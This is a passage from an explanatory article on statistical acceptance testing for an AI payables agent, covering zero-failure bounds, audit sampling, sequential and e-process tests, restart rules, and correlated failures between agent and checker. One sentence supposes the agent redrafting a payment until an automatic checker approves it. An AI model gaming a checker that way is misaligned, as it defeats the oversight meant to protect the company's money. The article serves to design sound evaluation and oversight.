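| Uniform, plus 10,000 earlier clean runs | 51% | 80% |
| Uniform, plus 1,000 earlier runs with 10 failures | under 0.1% | 5% |

After 299 runs, the answer depends mostly on what the company already believed. Even 29,956 clean runs don't settle the question if the company gives weight to the ten earlier failures. It may have good reason to disregard them, for instance if engineers found and fixed a single cause of all ten, but then the case for granting the permission depends on the repair as well as the test.

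Winkler and colleagues think that people should use prior knowledge when estimating a risk. In the dye example, their prior for the new dye has an average risk of 0.15%, which was the old dye's risk, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. Both results use the same patients, so the sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the prior.

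They also show that a high, seemingly cautious estimate of a test's false-positive rate can make a positive result too easy to dismiss. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 ÷ 13,000. Using this upper bound as the actual rate gave Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, whereas using a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. A company could make the same mistake when a fraud alarm goes off for the first time.

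An informative prior can considerably reduce the testing needed for a permission to pay. If the company counts 10,000 earlier clean runs in full, it needs only about 20,000 new ones to reach 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.01%. But the earlier runs then make up a third of the evidence, and they may come from an older model or easier invoices. A vendor who wants to pass also has an incentive to choose a generous prior, so the company should settle the prior before the test and check whether the agent would still pass under a more sceptical one.

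### Sampling dollars instead of payments

All of these calculations count a wrong payment of $50 and a wrong payment of $50,000 as one failure each. Auditors take the amounts into account with monetary-unit sampling. They select individual dollars from a ledger and check the payments that contain them, so a $50,000 payment is a thousand times as likely to be checked as a $50 payment.

National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who developed it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton and presented results in 1963. Their problem was that audit samples often contain no errors. Standard methods calculate the margin of error from how much the observed errors vary, so a sample with no errors gives a margin of zero. Finding a few errors doesn't help much. In one simulation with samples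 of 100 items and an error rate of 1%, the true total error exceeded the calculated upper limit 48.5% of the time, when it should have done so 2.5% of the time.

Suppose the payables agent processes a year's 250,000 invoices in a sandbox, a copy of the payment system that moves no real money. The ledger totals $1.25 billion, or $5,000 per payment on average, and no payment exceeds $50,000. To select 300 dollars, the auditor divides the total by 300, which gives an interval of about $4.17 million. The auditor picks a random dollar within the first interval, then keeps a running total down the list of payments to find every 4.17-millionth dollar after it. The auditor checks in full each payment that contains a selected dollar.

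If all 300 are correct, the zero-failure formula applies to dollars as it does to runs. At 95% confidence, at most about 1% of the dollars in the ledger, or $12.5 million, are wrong. If the auditor had selected 300 payments with equal probability, the bound would be about 1% of payments, or 2,500. In the worst case, each of those is for $50,000, which totals $125 million. Sampling by value makes the bound ten times tighter because the largest payment is ten times the average.

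The loss budget of $50,000 is 0.004% of the ledger's value. Bounding the error at that level takes about 75,000 selected dollars, all of them correct. The plan based on 29,956 clean runs is shorter, but it relies on an assumed average loss of $2,000 per failure. Without that assumption, and with each loss limited only by the $50,000 cap, a count of payments would need about 749,000 clean runs, three times as many as there are payments in the ledger. Monetary-unit sampling doesn't require a guess at the average loss, but it needs about 45,000 more selections than the shorter plan. Somewhat fewer than 75,000 payments need to be checked, because a payment larger than the sampling interval of about $16,700 always contains at least one selected dollar and may contain several.

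Sampling reduces the checking, but the agent still has to process all the invoices before there is a ledger to sample. The method therefore makes most sense when runs are cheap and careful checks are expensive. The bound applies only to the ledger the auditor sampled, and extending it to next year's payments requires assuming they will be similar.

When a selected payment is partly wrong, the auditor works out what share of it is wrong and applies that share to the whole interval. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) gives an example with a $300,000 interval, where a $100 error in a $1,000 item is a 10% error and so projects to $30,000 of error in the population. For an item larger than the interval, the auditor counts only the actual error, because such an item was certain to be selected and represents only itself. The upper bound is higher than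 the sum of these projections because it always includes an allowance for errors the sample missed, even when the sample is clean.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) extends the idea with bounds that remain valid after each item is checked. It also uses a limit that involves no probability. If the auditor has checked payments making up 40% of the ledger's value and found them all correct, then at most 60% of the value can be wrong. This limit is useful when a few large payments make up much of the total.

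### Errors that sampling the ledger misses

Monetary-unit sampling assumes that an item can be wrong by no more than its recorded amount. This holds when the agent pays too much or pays the wrong supplier, provided the auditor samples by the amount paid. If the agent sends $50,000 against a $5,000 invoice, the ledger shows $50,000, of which $45,000 is wrong. If the auditor sampled by invoice amount instead, this payment would be only a tenth as likely to be selected, and the error would be nine times the invoice amount.

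Underpayments are harder to find. If the agent pays $5 on a $50,000 invoice, the auditor's sample has to include one of those five dollars to catch the error. If the agent never pays the invoice, the ledger has no dollars from it to sample. The supplier may charge interest or stop deliveries even though the sample may contain no errors. A duplicate payment appears in the ledger, but each entry looks correct by itself, so the auditor has to search for a matching payment as well as compare the selected one with its invoice.

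These gaps matter especially for a payables agent. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reviews research that found errors in accounts payable and purchases tended to be understatements, meaning the books showed less than they should have. The data came from audits selected because they contained many errors, so they show little about how common understatements are, but they do show that the method can miss a familiar kind of error in these accounts.

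GAO's remedy is to sample from a separate source. To check whether the records are complete, the auditor selects items from a list that should contain every item, such as a shipping log, and traces each one to the accounts. Someone testing the payables agent could sample from the log of incoming invoices, or from warehouse records of goods received, and check that each sampled item led to exactly one correct payment or to a justified hold. The invoice log would be a poor choice if the agent maintains it, because an invoice the agent overlooked would be missing from both the log and the payment records.

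Warehouse records may not show prices, and without amounts the tester can't sample by dollars. GAO suggests instead taking a random sample of the items, at least 25% larger than monetary-unit sampling would have required, though it calls the 25% a rough estimate. For the payables agent, the tester can also return to the zero-failure formula and count goods received without a correct payment as failures. With 2,995 records and no failures, the rate of missed or wrong payments is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, but this still doesn't limit the value of those errors.

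## What happens if a run fails, and when may the test stop?

A zero-failure plan at 95% confidence rejects about one in four agents whose failure rate is a tenth of the allowed maximum. The company can avoid many of these false rejections by deciding beforehand to allow a few failures, or by using a sequential test, in which the tester weighs the evidence after each run and may stop early.

### Plans that allow a few failures

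A plan that allows c failures passes an agent if n runs contain c failures or fewer. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of passing comes from the binomial distribution:

P(pass) = Σ [n! ÷ (d! × (n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d), summed over d = 0, 1, …, c.

When c = 0, this is the zero-failure formula. The tester finds n by setting p to the tolerable failure rate and raising n until the chance of passing falls to 5%.

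| Failures allowed | Runs to exclude a 1% rate | Runs to exclude a 0.01% rate | Chance of rejecting an agent ten times better than the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,956 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 773 | about 77,500 | 1% |

All four plans give a bad agent the same 5% chance of passing. The extra runs protect good agents.

An operating characteristic curve shows how a plan treats agents of every quality, by plotting the chance of passing against the true failure rate. The example in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, is a factory plan that inspects 52 items and allows three defects. A shipment with 1% defective items passes 99.8% of the time, one with 7% passes half the time, and one with 12% still passes 11.5% of the time. The same calculation for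 the four agent plans gives these chances of passing:

| True failure rate | 299 runs, 0 failures | 473 runs, 1 failure | 628 runs, 2 failures | 773 runs, 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

An agent with a 0.5% failure rate is within the limit, yet each of the four plans rejects it more than half the time. To pass reliably, an agent needs a failure rate several times lower than the limit.

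NIST's method for choosing a plan is to fix two points on the curve, one for false acceptance and one for false rejection. Suppose the company wants to pass an agent with a 1% failure rate at most 5% of the time and one with a 0.1% failure rate at least 95% of the time. The shortest plan that meets both requirements has 628 runs and allows two failures.

### An exact bound after some failures

The tester can also work backwards from the results to find which failure rates they exclude. The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, sets the 95% upper bound at the failure rate that would produce that many failures or fewer only 5% of the time. It is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation. After 299 clean runs, the bound is just under 1%. If one of the 299 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, although the observed rate is only 0.33%.

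When the failure rate is low, its upper bound is about 3.0 ÷ n after no failures (the rule of three), 4.7 ÷ n after one, 6.3 ÷ n after two and 7.8 ÷ n after three. Many statistics programs instead report a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. After 299 runs without a failure, the upper end of that interval is 1.23%, so a tester who used that number would wrongly conclude that the agent had failed the 299-run test.

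The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before the test, because switching plans after seeing failures weakens the test, even if each plan is sound by itself. Suppose the tester plans 299 clean runs, sees one failure, and switches to the 473-run plan because it allows one. An agent with a 1% failure rate then has two ways to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the tester is willing to extend the test again to 628 and then to 773 runs, the chance rises to about 11%.

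### Starting again until the record is clean

A worse rule is to reset the count to zero after each failure and stop when 299 runs in a row succeed. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and about a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. With unlimited attempts, any agent with a failure rate below 100% eventually passes.

The average wait follows from a short argument. To get m clean runs in a row, the agent must first get m − 1 and then make one more run, which sends the count back to zero with probability p. If E(m) is the average number of runs needed, then E(m) = E(m − 1) + 1 + p × E(m), and solving this step by step gives

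E(m) = [(1 − p)^(−m) − 1] ÷ p.

An agent with a 1% failure rate passes after about 1,900 runs on average, or two days of the payables agent's work. At 2% it takes about 21,000 runs, and at 5% about 92 million. Requiring a long streak therefore still keeps out very bad agents in practice, but requiring a short one doesn't. If software drops human approval after ten clean actions in a row and restarts the count after each failure, an agent that fails half the time no longer needs approval after about 2,000 actions on average.

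Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove a general version of this result. If every look at the evidence has at least some fixed chance of being misleadingly good, regardless of earlier results, repeated looks eventually produce a false release. They study a single task in which an AI system drafts an answer, scores it and revises it until the score is high enough. The payables agent could have the same problem within one run if it keeps redrafting a payment until an automatic checker approves it.

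*Some binary start-up demonstration tests and associated inferential methods* (Balakrishnan, Koutras and Milienos, 2013) traces the restart rule to a 1983 test by Hahn and Gage for equipment such as lawn mowers, fire alarms and power generators. A unit passed once it had started successfully a set number of times in a row, regardless of earlier failures. A later version, described in *Start-up demonstration tests with rejection of units upon observing d failures* (Balakrishnan and Chan), rejects the unit after a set number of failures.

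A tester can safely allow restarts by limiting the number of failures and requiring a longer streak of clean runs. Suppose the tester allows one restart and rejects the agent at the second failure. Two attempts at 299 clean runs in a row would give an agent with a 1% failure rate almost a 10% chance of passing. Raising the streak to 366 lowers that chance to 5%. The limit works only if the tester counts every attempt, so a company that relies on a vendor's test should ask to see the failed attempts as well as the clean one.

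### Testing again after a repair

Retesting after a repair differs from restarting because the agent has changed. Suppose the payables agent paid a credit note, which records money the supplier owes the company, as if it were an invoice. Engineers might add a check on the document type before the payment tool runs. Rerunning the credit note and getting a correct result isn't a repair, since an agent that samples its output may handle the same case correctly most of the time. If the old agent failed on this case 10% of the time, the repaired agent must handle it correctly 29 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it now fails less often.

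Those repeats check the repair but can't count towards acceptance, because the engineers chose the case knowing the agent had failed it. The fresh acceptance test needs new cases drawn from the mix the agent will meet in use, excluding any the engineers studied during the repair. The tester again sets the failure criteria and the number of runs beforehand. Clean runs by the old version don't count, because they came from a different agent.

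Giving a repaired agent the same test again is sometimes not strict enough, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) show in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. They worked on software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company offered to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. Statistically, 6,636 demands with one failure would have supported the same claim, but nobody was willing to license a reactor with a known fault. Any failure therefore meant a repair and another test.

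A failure early in the first test is a reason to doubt the software and perhaps the people who built it, and running a second test of the same length ignores that evidence. Littlewood and Wright instead start from a uniform prior and keep counting the failure after the repair. The total number of demands must then reach 6,635 if there has been one failure and 8,402 if there have been two. If the software fails on the first demand, the repaired version must complete 6,634 more without failing. That number falls to 5,635 if the failure comes on the 1,000th demand, and to 2,033 if it comes on the 4,602nd, the last demand of the first test.

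For a tolerable failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the same method requires 472 runs in total after one failure. If the payables agent failed on run 50, its repaired version would need 422 clean runs. If it failed on run 250, the repaired version would need 222, fewer than in the original test.

The shorter test is hard to justify for an agent built on a language model. Littlewood and Wright explicitly assume that a repair doesn't introduce a serious new fault, but a new sentence in an agent's instructions can change how it handles every invoice, including the ones it used to get right. It is safer to use their rule only to lengthen the second test after an early failure. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, examines the related problem of how far an old system's record can support a replacement that its makers believe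 is better.

Repeatedly repairing and retesting an agent can also have the same effect as restarting a failed test. If ten successive versions all have a failure rate of 1% and each takes a new 299-run test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The company can prevent this by dividing its 5% risk allowance among the versions, for example by giving 2.5% to the first and halving the share for each later one. The first four tests then require 368, 437, 505 and 574 clean runs. The total chance of accepting a bad version stays below 5% however many the vendor submits, and each new test needs about 69 more runs than the last.

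### Weighing the evidence after each run

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, doesn't require the tester to fix the number of runs in advance. The tester chooses two failure rates, one good and one bad, and after each run calculates how much more likely the results so far would be from an agent with the good rate than from one with the bad rate.

Take 1% as the bad rate and 0.1% as the good one. A clean run has probability 0.999 for the good agent and 0.99 for the bad one, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.0091. A failure has probability 0.001 for the good agent and 0.01 for the bad one, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.1. The evidence starts at 1, and the tester accepts the agent if it reaches 20. With no failures, this takes

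ln(20) ÷ ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) = 2.996 ÷ 0.00905 ≈ 332 clean runs.

To make up for a failure, the agent needs about 254 more clean runs (ln(10) ÷ 0.00905). An agent with one failure therefore passes after about 586 clean runs, whether the failure came early or late, unless the tester has already rejected it.

Wald's test also has a threshold for rejection. If the tester sets it at 1/20, the test rejects an agent that fails twice in the first 179 runs or three times in the first 435. With both thresholds in place, testing an agent with a 0.1% failure rate takes about 420 runs on average, and the test rejects it about 2% of the time. Testing an agent with a 1% rate takes about 250 runs on average, and the agent passes just under 5% of the time. The fixed plan with similar error rates takes up to 628 runs. The tester can end it at the third failure, which an agent with a 1% rate reaches after a little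 under 300 runs on average.

Tests take longest when the agent's failure rate falls between the two named rates. At a rate of about 0.4%, the effects of clean runs and failures roughly cancel out, and the evidence can fluctuate for a long time. A chapter on reliability testing from SaRS, Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, notes that a sequential test can last longer than a fixed one but is shorter on average when the item is at least as good as the value the test defines as good. The company can set a maximum number of runs and refuse the permission if the evidence hasn't reached 20 by then. This keeps the 5% limit on false acceptance but rejects some additional good agents.

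### Why the tester may stop at any time

The evidence in Wald's test is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 at any stopping point if the agent is bad. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) notes that the p-values used in ordinary significance tests need a sample size fixed in advance, while an e-process allows testers to check the evidence any number of times.

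The usual explanation is a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the agent is better than its limit. In the example, each clean run multiplies the gambler's money by 1.0091 and each failure leaves a tenth of it. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1.

The game is fair if the agent is exactly at 1%, and the gambler loses on average if the agent is worse. In either case, no rule for when to leave can raise the gambler's expected money above the starting $1. Suppose the gambler leaves on reaching $20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the expected amount would exceed 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible. So a bad agent has at most a 5% chance of ever bringing the evidence to 20, however often the tester looks. This result is called Ville's inequality and dates from 1939.

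A tester can also combine batches by multiplying their evidence. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses this property for tests that adapt as they go. If 200 clean runs on Monday give evidence of 6.1 and another 132 on Tuesday give 3.3, the product is just over 20. This is valid even if the tester decided to continue only after seeing Monday's result. The tester still may not drop a bad result from Monday and keep a good one from Tuesday, because that is a restart.

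The good rate of 0.1% sets the size of the bet and isn't an assumption about the agent. If 0.1% is a poor guess, the test takes longer, but the 5% limit still holds.

| Good rate chosen for the bet | Clean runs needed with no failures | Extra clean runs after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | None are enough |
| 0.01% | 302 | 463 |
| 0.1% | 332 | 254 |
| 0.5% | 595 | 138 |

The first row is the zero-failure plan, in which the gambler stakes everything on each run and loses it all at the first failure. The 0.1% bet needs 33 more runs than that plan, but it lets the agent recover from a failure. A tester who can't choose a bet can split the $1 equally among several. If the $1 is split among the bets in the last three rows, the total is always at least a third of what the best of them would have made alone, so the split takes at most about 120 more clean runs than the 0.1% bet.

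The payables agent's tolerable rate is 0.01%. With a good rate of 0.001%, the sequential test needs about 33,300 clean runs, and each failure adds about 25,600 more. A failure near the end of the 29,956-run plan would have wasted almost six weeks of testing. In the sequential test, the company could keep the evidence and continue for about another month.

### AgentAssay's three verdicts and its savings

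Software for testing agents has begun to use these methods. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) presents a tool that checks whether an agent has become worse after a change to its model, instructions or tools. The tester sets a minimum pass rate, and AgentAssay runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

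In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100, but a pass after 200. The inconclusive verdict is useful because it distinguishes a bad agent from one that hasn't been tested enough. To show a pass rate of at least 99%, the method requires 381 runs without a failure instead of 299, mainly because its interval is two-sided.

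An inconclusive verdict comes with the number of additional trials required. If the tester runs them and recalculates the same kind of interval, the agent gets a second chance to pass, just as it did when the tester moved from 299 runs to 473. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, addresses this weakness with intervals built from e-processes, which stay valid as the tester updates them. In experiments, it reached a chosen precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than other methods, partly by using a second model to predict results for unevaluated samples.

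AgentAssay also offers Wald's test, which avoids the problem. Bhardwaj compared it with a fixed-size test of 100 trials on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, using four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wald's test stopped after 22 trials, 78% fewer. The error limits were a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one.

We can learn little from the saving about how the test handles failures, because every agent passed every trial. Each trial therefore added the same evidence, and the test always stopped at about the same point. A zero-failure plan with a tolerable failure rate of 10% and the same 10% chance of false acceptance would also have taken 22 runs. Passing all of the fixed 100 trials shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, while 22 clean runs show only that it is below about 13%, a bound far too high for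 payments.

Bhardwaj also calculates an example with a threshold of 90% and a bad pass rate of 80%. Bhardwaj reports that the test takes an average of 52 trials if the agent's pass rate is 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%, but the paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases.

In the experiment, the fixed test and Wald's test both had a reported power of zero, meaning that neither detected a change. The pass rate had not changed, so there was nothing for them to detect. AgentAssay's other method, which compares summaries of the tools, steps and costs in each run, flagged differences in 86% of comparisons, but the runs it flagged had all passed. Bhardwaj had not yet tested the tool on agents made worse on purpose, which would show how often it catches real failures.

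One of AgentAssay's shortcuts is to start a new test with evidence from an earlier one. Bhardwaj warns that this weakens the error limit if the earlier runs came from a different version of the agent. In the 1% against 0.1% example, starting the evidence score at 10 instead of 1 would let the agent pass after 77 clean runs. If the old evidence no longer applies, a bad agent's chance of passing could be as high as 50%.

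### A certificate that doesn't assume independence

In August 2026, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, published a certificate based on an e-process. They had in mind teams that watch a reliability dashboard and release an agent when the number looks good enough. Their evidence after R runs is

E = ∏ [1 + λ × (y − p₀)], multiplied over all R runs,

where y is 1 for a clean run and 0 for a failure, p₀ is the success rate that the agent has to beat, and λ is the size of the bet. The tester must choose λ for each run before seeing its result. The certificate is issued when E reaches 20, for a 5% error limit. With p₀ = 0.99 and λ = 0.909, a clean run multiplies E by 1.0091 and a failure multiplies it by 0.1, so Wald's test is one case of this method.

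The test doesn't require independent runs. It tests the claim that on every run, given everything that happened before, the agent's chance of success is at most p₀. This is a stronger claim than saying that each run on its own has at most that chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a single coin toss that decides every run. Before the toss, each run has a 50% chance of success, but the first result determines all the others. A test of whether the agent beats 50% would then issue a certificate half the time instead of 5%. So the method allows many kinds of dependence, but the tester still has to ask whether earlier results could make later successes more likely.

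To check their software, Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 series of 500 runs with a success rate of exactly 80%. Because p₀ was also 80%, any certificate was false. They tried six bet sizes, and the highest rate of false certificates was 4.71%, against a limit of 5%. The software behaved as the theory predicts in those simulations, but the simulations don't measure how often the certificate would be wrong about real agents, whose success rates can change during a test.

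The paper also reports that the average time to a certificate ranged from 14.6 runs with the largest bet to 403.9 with the smallest, and concludes that a poor choice of bet makes detection 28 times slower. Those times come from the simulated series in which the certificate was false, so they are a poor guide to choosing a bet for a good agent. With the largest bet, the evidence reaches 20 after 14 clean runs, but each failure wipes out 99% of it. An agent with a 90% success rate would complete its first 14 runs without a failure only about 23% of the time, and after a failure its evidence would tend to keep shrinking. A smaller bet, designed for a 90% success rate, would need roughly 80 runs but would nearly always reach 20.

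Once issued, the certificate is permanent. Bhardwaj and colleagues took a simulated agent that had earned one after 14 runs and gave it 340 failures in a row, and the certificate remained in force. This is statistically correct, because the 5% limit covers the chance that a bad agent's evidence ever reaches 20, and later failures don't change whether it did. Strictly, reaching 20 is evidence against the claim that the agent was too unreliable on every run of the test, so the agent could have been good early and become worse since. A payables agent should lose its permission long before its 340th bad payment in a row, so the company needs a separate rule for withdrawing it.

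## Do 1,000 recorded clean runs amount to 1,000 independent trials?

The zero-failure formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a tester produced 1,000 clean runs by giving the payables agent the same ten invoices 100 times each, those runs could provide less evidence than 100 independent runs. A clean record is also weaker evidence if the grader misses some failures, or if a second agent that checks the payments makes the same mistakes as the payables agent.

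### Which invoice arrives and what the agent does with it

Which invoice arrives and how the agent handles it both depend on chance, and repeating the same invoice tests only the handling. If a tester picks 30 invoices and runs each one 100 times without a failure, the 3,000 clean runs still cover only 30 invoices.

NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes an AI system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the payables agent only ever had to process those 30 invoices, equally often, the 100 clean runs of each invoice would each count as a full trial, and the 3,000 runs together would put the average failure rate across the 30 below 0.1% at 95% confidence. But the company wants to know how the agent will handle next year's invoices, and for that purpose the 30 are a small sample.

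### The effective number of runs

Suppose a tester runs n cases m times each. The variance of the measured failure rate, which describes how much it would change from one such test to another, has two parts, as Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, set out:

variance = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × m).

B is the variance between cases, which is large when some cases are much harder than others. W is the variance between runs of the same case. Running each case more times reduces only the part of the estimate's variance that contains W.

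The correlation within a case is r = B ÷ (B + W). If all the runs were independent, the variance would be (B + W) ÷ (n × m). Dividing the actual variance by this gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

The effective number of runs is the actual number divided by the design effect. For 30 cases run 100 times each with r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent ones.

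| Correlation within a case (r) | Effective number of runs | Upper 95% bound after 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

In the last row the case alone decides whether the agent fails, so the 99 repeats of each invoice add nothing.

When failures are rare, r is roughly the chance that the agent fails again if the tester reruns a case it has just failed. An agent that has a one-in-ten chance of mishandling each foreign-currency invoice and never errs on other invoices has an r of about 0.1.

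*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, a 2026 paper on errors in agents' stored notes, calls the design effect "a rule of thumb applied to a variance". A zero-failure test depends instead on the chance of a completely clean record, but here a direct calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time on one kind of invoice and never on any other. A hundred runs on an invoice of that kind will almost certainly include a failure, so the agent passes only if none of the 30 invoices in the test is of that kind. The chance of that is 5% when the kind makes up 9.5% of all invoices. The agent's overall failure rate is then 0.95%, close to the 1.1% in the table.

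### How similar repeated runs are

The design effect is standard in veterinary research, where animals in the same herd tend to share diseases. According to *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, r is typically between 0 and 0.05 for diseases that don't spread between animals, and values above 0.4 are uncommon.

Correlations for agents are often much higher. Mustahsan and colleagues ran several agents on two sets of research questions, mostly 64 times per question, and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. At those values, 3,000 runs across 30 cases would give as much information as 39 to 96 independent runs. The paper treats a high r as a good sign because it means the agent behaves consistently, but it also means that repeating cases in an acceptance test adds little information.

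Coding agents show the same pattern. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on 128 tasks that a small coding agent attempted eight times each. The agent failed all eight attempts on 83 tasks and solved 10 every time, so only 35 had mixed results. The variation within tasks was about a third of what independent runs would have shown, which implies an r of about 0.66. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports on an agent that solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none.

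*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* reports a lower r of 0.077 for ten runs on each of 36 facts, which makes its 360 runs equivalent to about 213 independent ones. All these figures come from tasks on which the agents often failed, and nobody has measured r for an agent that makes one bad payment in 10,000.

Different invoices can also be related. Suppose the 29,956 runs in the payables agent's test cover 300 suppliers with about 100 invoices each, and the agent tends to misread particular suppliers' layouts. If r within a supplier is 0.1, the runs are worth about 2,750 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. This correlation matters less if the permission covers only suppliers already on file and the test includes all of them in their usual proportions, because the agent can't receive an invoice from a supplier that the test left out.

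Runs close together in time might share a server fault or a slow database. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for this in a large set of agent missions and found a design effect of at most 1.15. They ran all the missions within about four hours on one day, so they could not measure differences between days.

### More invoices or more repeats

You can't estimate r from a test without failures. Every case has the same observed failure rate, zero, so B and W are both zero and the formula for r becomes 0 ÷ 0. Veterinarians have the same problem when they try to show that a country is free of a cattle disease. In a review of the statistical methods for this, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out that data from a disease-free country contain only true negatives and false positives, so researchers can't use them to estimate how the disease would cluster and have to assume it instead.

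The tester could estimate r from an earlier version of the agent that did fail, but the new version may fail differently. The safest choice is to assume r = 1 and count each invoice once, however often the agent processed it. Ruling out a 1% failure rate then takes 299 different invoices.

For a fixed number of runs, testing new cases always gives an estimate at least as precise as repeating old ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between cases is five times the variance between repeated runs of the same case. Running 100 cases four times each gives a margin of error 68% smaller than running ten cases 40 times each.

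Repeats make sense when cases are expensive to prepare. Suppose a person spends $5 of time working out the correct payment for each new invoice, and each run then costs $0.50. The number of repeats that gives the most information per dollar is

m = √[(cost of a case ÷ cost of a run) × (1 − r) ÷ r],

which is nine or ten runs per invoice if r is 0.1, and about three if r is 0.5. A tester who assumes 0.1 and chooses ten runs, when r is really 0.5, gets no more information per dollar than from running each invoice once. Since a clean test never reveals the mistake, it is better to choose too few repeats than too many.

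The payables agent's company has 1,000 new invoices a day, so it can usually run the agent once on each. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests adding a second run on a random subset. If the two runs always agree, the tester can estimate the average result on the tested invoices much more precisely, but the estimate for the wider population of invoices doesn't improve.

Running the same test cases repeatedly is better for finding cases an agent can fail than for measuring how often it fails overall. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave one model 5,694 safety-test prompts. Increasing the runs per prompt from five to 150 barely changed the overall rate of unsafe responses, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but about doubled the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response, from 771 to 1,554.

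### Two agents that fail together

A company might add a second agent to check the payables agent's work. If each agent fails on 1% of payments and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of payments, which is the tolerable failure rate. The company would then need to show only a 1% failure rate for each agent, which takes 299 clean runs per agent instead of 29,956. The smaller number of runs is enough only if the failures are independent.

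Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that assumption in the same paper as their certificate. They fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the main results. In each of 18,000 missions on retail and financial tasks, one agent did part of the work and handed it to a second. Ordinary code rather than a model scored both agents. The first agent ran the model mistral-small-24b in every mission. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor in the rest.

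| Second agent | Both would fail if independent | Both failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| Different vendor | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.5% |

When both agents ran the same model, the second failed 92% of the missions that the first had failed. If a checker missed that share of the payables agent's errors, the rate of uncaught errors would be 0.92%, not 0.01%.

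Changing the model helped somewhat, but changing the vendor as well made no clear difference. The same-vendor pair has the lowest share in the last column mainly because its second agent was weaker and often failed alone, which does not make it a better checker. That agent also failed on 97% of the missions that the first had failed, compared with 87% for the agent from a different vendor. To allow for the agents' different failure rates, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared odds ratios, which measure how much a failure by one agent raises the odds that the other fails too. The ratio was about 780 for the same model, 130 for the same vendor and 110 for a different vendor, and the last two did not differ significantly. The experiment is weak evidence about vendors in general because it tried only one substitute of each kind, and the substitutes differed in ability as well as origin.

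Part of the overlap could come from the handoff, because an error by the first agent gives the second a bad starting point. But in a smaller experiment where agents worked separately on the same mission, pairs running the same model failed together on 83–85% of the missions that at least one of them failed. The agents in the main experiment failed almost 40% of the time, far more often than a company would accept from an agent handling its payments. The second agent was also doing its own part of the work, and an agent whose only job is to compare an account number with the supplier file might do better.

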